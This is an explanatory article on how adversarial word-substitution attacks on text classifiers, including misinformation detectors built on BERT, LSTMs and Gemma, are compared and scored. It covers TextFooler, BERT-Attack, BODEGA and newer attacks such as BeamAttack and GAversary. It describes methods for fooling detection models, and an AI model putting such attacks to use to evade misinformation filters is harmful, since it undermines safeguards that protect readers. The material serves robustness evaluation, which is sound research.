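Readers can learn little about what is wrong with a classifier from a table of named attacks, because TextBugger mixes typos with synonyms, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack differ in their substitutes, filters and limits at the same time. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) proposes evaluating models by the kind and degree of perturbation instead of by single attacks.

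Consider two invented classifiers, with the accuracy of each when an attack may change 5% or 20% of the words.

| Classifier | Typos, 5% | Typos, 20% | Synonyms, 5% | Synonyms, 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 62% | 41% | 71% | 55% |
| Second | 78% | 70% | 58% | 33% |

The two classifiers have similar averages, 57% and 60%, but suit different jobs. The second would be better for filtering abuse, where people misspell insults on purpose, and the first for sorting customer reviews, where wording varies more than spelling. The table can also guide fixes, such as adding spelling correction to the first classifier.

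Some experiments already work this way. Pruthi and colleagues reported separate results for each kind of typo, and for one and two typos. The 2021 benchmark varied the number of substitutes per word from 10 to 70 before setting its limits. Accuracy fell as the number rose, but levelled off at around 50.

Testers still need a good search when they organise results by type of edit, and they have to decide whether each figure describes random edits or the worst ones an attack can find. Random edits measure how well the classifier copes with ordinary variation in writing. Against a deliberate attacker, each figure is only an upper bound on robustness, and a defence that hides its scores could make every figure look better than it should.

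## Judging a new attack against the baselines

A paper that introduces an attack usually reports that it has a higher success rate than TextFooler or BERT-Attack. The improvement may come from a better search method or better substitutes, but it may also come from looser constraints, more queries, or a badly configured baseline.

### Changing one part at a time

To find the cause, a tester runs versions of the two attacks that differ in one part and match in everything else.

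| Possible cause | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Better search | Run both searches with the same substitutes, constraints and query budget |
| Better substitutes | Give the same search each source of substitutes in turn |
| Looser constraints | Run each attack under both sets of constraints |
| More queries | Compare success rates at the same number of queries |
| Badly configured rival | Tune both attacks on the same development data |

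If the attacks differ in both search and constraints, the tester needs four runs, because each search has to run under each set of constraints. Let $S(s, c)$ be the success rate of search $s$ under constraints $c$. The gap between the new attack and the old one then splits into two parts:

$$S(\text{new},\text{new})-S(\text{old},\text{old}) = \underbrace{S(\text{new},\text{old})-S(\text{old},\text{old})}_{\text{effect of the search}} + \underbrace{S(\text{new},\text{new})-S(\text{new},\text{old})}_{\text{effect of the constraints}}$$

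A paper that compares the two attacks as published gives only the left-hand side.

### TextFooler and the genetic attack

Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler was stronger than the genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues. The two attacks differ in their constraints as well as their search methods. According to Morris and colleagues, TextFooler accepts substitutes with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the genetic attack requires at least 0.75.

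Morris and colleagues ran both searches against BERT on 1,000 movie reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with TFAdjusted's strict ones, which they had set using human ratings.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TextFooler's | Greedy with ranking | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
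| Strict | Greedy with ranking | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
| Strict | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

The genetic search performed best both times, but it used 42 times as many queries with TextFooler's constraints and 164 times as many with the strict ones.

Now suppose a paper had compared only the greedy search under the loose constraints with the genetic search under the strict ones. Greedy search would have appeared to win by 79.1 points. By the formula above, the change of search contributes −1.4 points and the change of constraints +80.5. (Changing the constraints first gives −3.9 and +83.0, so the split depends slightly on the order.)

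Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported advantage came from looser constraints. They reached this by elimination, since they didn't run TextFooler's search under the genetic attack's original constraints. The original comparison also used different LSTMs and reviews of different lengths, which could account for some of the gap. Either way, the comparison wasn't good evidence that greedy search was better.

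The experiment also doesn't prove that genetic search is always better. With 1,000 texts per run, chance could move the difference between two independent success rates by about two points under the loose constraints and nearly three under the strict ones. The 3.9-point lead is therefore fairly secure, but the 1.4-point lead could be due to chance, unless a text-by-text comparison shows that genetic search succeeded on nearly every text that greedy search did. In the benchmark by Yoo and colleagues, ranked greedy search was three points ahead on Yelp reviews with HowNet substitutes.

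Copying a competing attack's figures from an earlier paper is also risky. TextFooler's published results imply a success rate of 86.6% against BERT on movie reviews, but Morris and colleagues got 91.1% when they ran its search and constraints themselves. That 4.5-point gap is larger than the difference between the two searches.

TextAttack's documentation draws the practical conclusion: "we don't recommend to directly compare Attack Recipes out of the box".

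### BERT-Attack and TextFooler

BERT-Attack and TextFooler both use greedy search with ranking, so BERT-Attack's higher success rates can't be due to a better type of search. The attacks differ in their substitutes and in most of their constraints.

| Rule | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word similarity | No minimum | At least 0.7, according to its paper |
| Part of speech | No check | Must match |
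| Sentence similarity | Removes the least similar texts, at a threshold the paper doesn't give | Checks each candidate |
| Antonyms | Removes them in sentiment tasks | Relies on word vectors that separate them |
| Words it may change | A set percentage, taken from the top of the ranking | Any except stop words |

Li and colleagues argue that BERT's predictions make most of these checks unnecessary, but the antonym problem shows that this isn't always true.

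The BERT-Attack paper reports that the attack's altered texts were at least as similar to the originals as TextFooler's on all four classification datasets. On IMDB, both attacks had an average similarity score of 0.86, but BERT-Attack changed only about nine words per review, compared with 13 for TextFooler. Similarity usually falls as an attack changes more words, so the equal scores suggest that BERT-Attack's substitutes, on average, each moved the text further from the original than TextFooler's did.

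BERT-Attack's lower query count is an advantage for an attacker who pays for each request. But it doesn't show that BERT produces better synonyms, since substitutes that reverse the meaning also keep the count low. A very strict attack can have a low count too, because it soon runs out of candidates. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraints, greedy search's query count fell from 77 to 27, but its success rate also fell sharply.

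To separate these effects, a tester could run BERT's candidates under TextFooler's constraints, and TextFooler's candidates under BERT-Attack's. The CLARE paper came close to this by applying the same similarity check to both attacks. BERT-Attack did better than TextFooler on AG's News and worse on Yelp.

Li and colleagues also compared BERT-Attack with the genetic attack, which they apparently ran from TextAttack. On AG's News, the genetic attack left BERT with 51% accuracy, while TextFooler left it with 12.5%. Most of this gap probably comes from the genetic attack's stricter constraints, since the two searches performed similarly on movie reviews under equal constraints. On the IMDB and fake news datasets, they ran the genetic attack on only 50 texts, so those results have a margin of error of about 14 points.

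### What makes a baseline strong

A strong baseline is the older attack at its best under the conditions that the new attack faces. The authors of a new attack should:

- run the older attack themselves, on the same classifier and texts
- tune both attacks on the same development data, with similar effort
- give both the same constraints and query budget
- include simple controls, such as changing words in random order and a plain greedy search
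- report how the success rate grows with the number of queries

The controls show how much of an attack's success rate depends on a sophisticated method. Berger and colleagues tried to improve text attacks with a method from image attacks that estimates gradients by querying the classifier. They also tested some crude attacks that visit the words in random order. One picks any permitted substitute, another always picks the substitute farthest from the original word, and a third always picks the closest. The table gives their results against BERT on movie reviews. "Strict" means the constraints that Yoo and colleagues used with the embedding list.

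| Attack | Success, strict | Success, no constraints | Queries, no constraints | Words changed, no constraints |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy with ranking | 17.8% | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| Estimated gradients | 20.4% | 97.9% | 119 | 17.8% |
| Closest substitute | 11.1% | 55.5% | 13 | 30.0% |
| Random substitute | 11.5% | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
| Farthest substitute | 12.3% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
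| Random substitute, repeated passes | 17.3% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |

Without constraints, repeated random substitution succeeded on 98.7% of texts with 16 queries each. A 99% success rate for a new attack in such a setting is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of its search. Ranked greedy search changed fewer than half as many words as random substitution, but the success rate doesn't measure this advantage.

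An average query count is also a poor basis for comparison, because one attack may succeed quickly on easy texts while another spends thousands of queries on hard ones. A curve is more informative. If $q_i$ is the number of queries an attack needs to break text $i$, or infinity if it never does, then its success rate within a budget of $q$ queries on $n$ texts is

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl|\{\, i : q_i \leq q \,\}\bigr|$$

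Suppose one attack succeeds on 60% of texts within 100 queries and 70% within 5,000, while another succeeds on 30% and 90%. Which attack is better depends on the query budget, and a table with one success rate per attack would not show this. Yoo and colleagues plotted success rate against query budget in their benchmark, and several of the curves crossed.

### Fixed targets and a combined score

Shared benchmarks remove some of the differences between papers by providing the same classifiers and texts. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) introduced BODEGA, a benchmark that covers four misinformation detection tasks: hyperpartisan news, propaganda, fact checking and rumours. Each task has about 400 texts to attack. The target classifiers are a bidirectional LSTM, BERT and two sizes of Google's Gemma language model. Later papers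 can test their attacks in the same framework, as *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* does.

BODEGA also became the basis of a competition, InCrediblAE, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. Participants received classifiers and texts and tried to produce adversarial examples. The competition added COVID-19 misinformation as a fifth task and replaced Gemma with a RoBERTa classifier trained on adversarial examples.

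Most attack papers set a minimum similarity and then report the success rate. Przybyła and colleagues point out that nobody knows where to set that minimum so that the correct label survives. Their score therefore has no cut-off and rewards similarity directly:

$$\text{BODEGA score} = \text{confusion} \times \text{semantic similarity} \times \text{character similarity}$$

Confusion is 1 if the classifier's prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a model trained to score how close two sentences are in meaning. Character similarity is one minus the ratio of the Levenshtein distance to the length of the longer text. The final result is the average over the texts.

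Very different attacks can get nearly the same score.

| Task | Attack | BODEGA score | Predictions changed | Semantic similarity | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperpartisan news | BAE | 0.36 | 60% | 0.61 | 589 |
| Hyperpartisan news | PWWS | 0.37 | 79% | 0.48 | 2,052 |
| Propaganda | BERT-Attack | 0.46 | 72% | 0.69 | 76 |
| Propaganda | PWWS | 0.46 | 74% | 0.67 | 132 |
| Propaganda | Genetic | 0.49 | 84% | 0.65 | 887 |

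On hyperpartisan news, PWWS changed many more predictions than BAE but preserved the original meaning less well. BODEGA's score doesn't account for the number of queries, which BODEGA records separately and doesn't limit. On propaganda, the genetic attack has the highest score by 0.03, but it made nearly 12 times as many queries as BERT-Attack.

Character similarity can favour the wrong edit. In "The food was really good", replacing "good" with "bad" takes three character operations, for a score of 1 − 3/24 = 0.875. Replacing it with "tasty" takes five, for a score of 1 − 5/25 = 0.80. The BLEURT score for "tasty" has to be at least 9% higher than the one for "bad" to make up the difference.

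Confusion also differs slightly from the attack success rate because, in BODEGA's untargeted setting, it counts any changed prediction, even if the classifier was wrong before the attack and right after it. The targeted setting avoids this by including only misinformation that the classifier correctly flagged before the attack.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the original label still applies. Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 best-scoring examples from each of the four tasks in BERT-Attack's run against the LSTM. In 14 of the 80 examples, the meaning had changed so much that the original label might no longer apply. Eight of those 14 were rumour threads. The competition's examples kept their meaning less often. *CLEF2024 InCrediblAE Manual Evaluation Dataset* contains majority judgements on 680 altered texts, of which 318 (47%) were judged to have kept their meaning, 246 to have changed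 it and 116 to make no sense. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Even with fixed target models, the baselines in BODEGA may be weak because it runs the older attacks at their default settings. It also omits BERT-Attack's step for words split into subwords, which was too slow on long texts. On the propaganda task, BERT-Attack scored 0.46 and BAE scored 0.14. Przybyła and colleagues attribute such gaps between similar attacks to small implementation details.

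### Checking two recent attacks

BeamAttack, from 2025, and GAversary, from June 2026, both report large gains over older attacks.

| Check | BeamAttack | GAversary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main rivals | BERT-Attack, DeepWordBug and the best competition entry | BAE and A2T |
| Same edits and constraints | No, it can also delete words | No, it has no part-of-speech or similarity rule |
| Tuning | Separate settings for each dataset and classifier | Preliminary runs, with conflicting settings in the paper |
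| Same query budget | No | No |
| Random-order or plain greedy control | No | No |
| Success at different query levels | For its own attack, on 30 texts | No |

Fazla and colleagues chose BeamAttack's beam width, number of substitutes and ranking method separately for each target, using small samples of development data. This is a reasonable way to tune an attack, but the older attacks were not tuned this way. BeamAttack also collects several successful texts and submits the one with the highest BLEURT similarity to the original. BLEURT also supplies the semantic part of the BODEGA score, so BeamAttack, unlike the older attacks, optimises part of the score used to evaluate it.

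The narrowest beam tested had a width of 10. A width of one is plain greedy search, so running it with and without deletions would have shown what the beam and the deletions each contributed.

Fazla and colleagues state that BeamAttack outperformed all other algorithms against BERT and the LSTM, but their results don't support this for the BODEGA score. Against BERT, the winning competition entry, OpenFact, scored higher than BeamAttack on four of the five tasks, including 0.91 to 0.84 on hyperpartisan news. BeamAttack did have the highest or joint-highest success rate on all five.

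The human evaluation is the most serious problem. On fact checking against RoBERTa, BeamAttack got the best BODEGA score in the comparison, 0.82. Nearly all the BeamAttack texts that the competition's judges read came from that task and model, and only 7% kept their meaning. In one example, "Rage Against the Machine stopped being together" became "Rage Against the Machine stopped being pants".

The way BODEGA scores fact checking helps explain the mismatch. Each text combines a short claim with longer evidence, and the semantic score is the average of the two. Unchanged evidence scores about 1, so an attack that changes only the claim can get 0.84, the same score as BeamAttack, even if the claim scores only 0.68. Changing "together" to "pants" takes seven character operations, but the average fact-checking text has 257 characters, so character similarity is still 0.97.

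GAversary has a different weakness. Singh and colleagues compared it with only two attacks, BAE and A2T, which they considered the best candidates. TextAttack's BAE recipe replaces words but can't insert them. A2T, which TextAttack describes as tuned for adversarial training, ranks words by gradient. Singh and colleagues didn't run TextFooler or the older genetic attack, although TextAttack includes both.

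The next table sets their results against BERT on movie reviews beside the greedy run by Morris and colleagues, which also used TextAttack.

| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A2T | 29.1% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 56.7% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 76.8% | 20.7% | 133 |
| TextFooler's search and constraints | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |

TextFooler's search and constraints did better than GAversary on all three measures, even though GAversary has fewer restrictions. The results come from separate runs, which may have used different BERT classifiers and averaged queries differently, but a 14-point gap is too large to ignore. On AG's News, GAversary reduced BERT's accuracy only from 95.1% to 73.2%, while TextFooler reduced a similar classifier's accuracy to 12.5% in its original paper, though TextFooler changed more words.

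The experiments in the GAversary paper would also be hard to repeat. The text gives a population of 60 and reports no improvement after 20 generations, while the settings table lists a population of 20 and a maximum of 30 generations.

### How a weak baseline misleads

Comparing a new attack with weak baselines can lead researchers to credit its success to the wrong idea. Singh and colleagues attribute GAversary's results against BAE and A2T to the exploratory power of its genetic search. A comparison with TextFooler would have raised the possibility that BAE and A2T were easy to beat.

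Someone relying on a defence risks believing it is safer than it is. The table shows the share of propaganda texts on which each attack changed the prediction in Fazla and colleagues' comparison.

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa with adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepWordBug | 36% | 17% |
| BERT-Attack | 70% | 32% |
| BeamAttack | 98% | 97% |

A developer who ran only the two older attacks would conclude that the RoBERTa classifier was about twice as robust as BERT, but under BeamAttack the difference almost disappears. The defended classifier was still harder to attack. BeamAttack needed over seven times as many queries per text as it did against BERT, and the semantic similarity of its texts fell from 0.77 to 0.55. Many of those texts may no longer fit their original labels, so the 97% probably overstates the classifier's real errors.

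BeamAttack is a useful comparison even without its full budget. In the small test described earlier, a beam of 10 was nearly as successful as a beam of 100, though the wider beam raised the BODEGA score from 0.44 to 0.55.

### Whether the old attacks are still enough

Researchers still treat the attacks from 2018 to 2020 as current. Ahmed and colleagues called TextFooler and BAE standard baselines in late 2025. In March 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested their detector against four attacks, the newest from 2020, and described all four as state of the art.

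Apart from allowing comparison with earlier results, these attacks still break newer classifiers. In BODEGA's targeted fact-checking test, the best attack scored 0.52 against the larger Gemma and 0.41 against BERT. (On hyperpartisan news, the larger Gemma was the hardest of the four classifiers to attack.)

An attack's age is also a poor guide to its strength. GAversary apparently does worse than TextFooler, which is seven years older. OpenFact won InCrediblAE by refining and combining older methods, including BERT-Attack, TextFooler, CLARE and the genetic attack. Against BERT on propaganda, OpenFact scored 0.68, while BERT-Attack at its default settings scored 0.43. The older methods seem to be limited more by their default settings than by their age.

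A default TextFooler run makes it possible to compare a new attack with earlier results, but it is too weak to be the only baseline. The evaluation should also include a tuned TextFooler run and the strongest recent attack that has the same access to the classifier. For a defence, withstanding the old attacks is a minimum requirement, and the adaptive tests described earlier matter more.

The standard attacks don't work against a service that returns only a label, so label-only attacks have their own, newer baselines. *LBA* (2026), which is designed for small query budgets, compares its altered texts with those of three other label-only attacks, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and HQA-Attack. In one film review, TextHoaxer changes "manages to escape the shackles" to "manages to eloped the cuffed", while LBA leaves the phrase unchanged.
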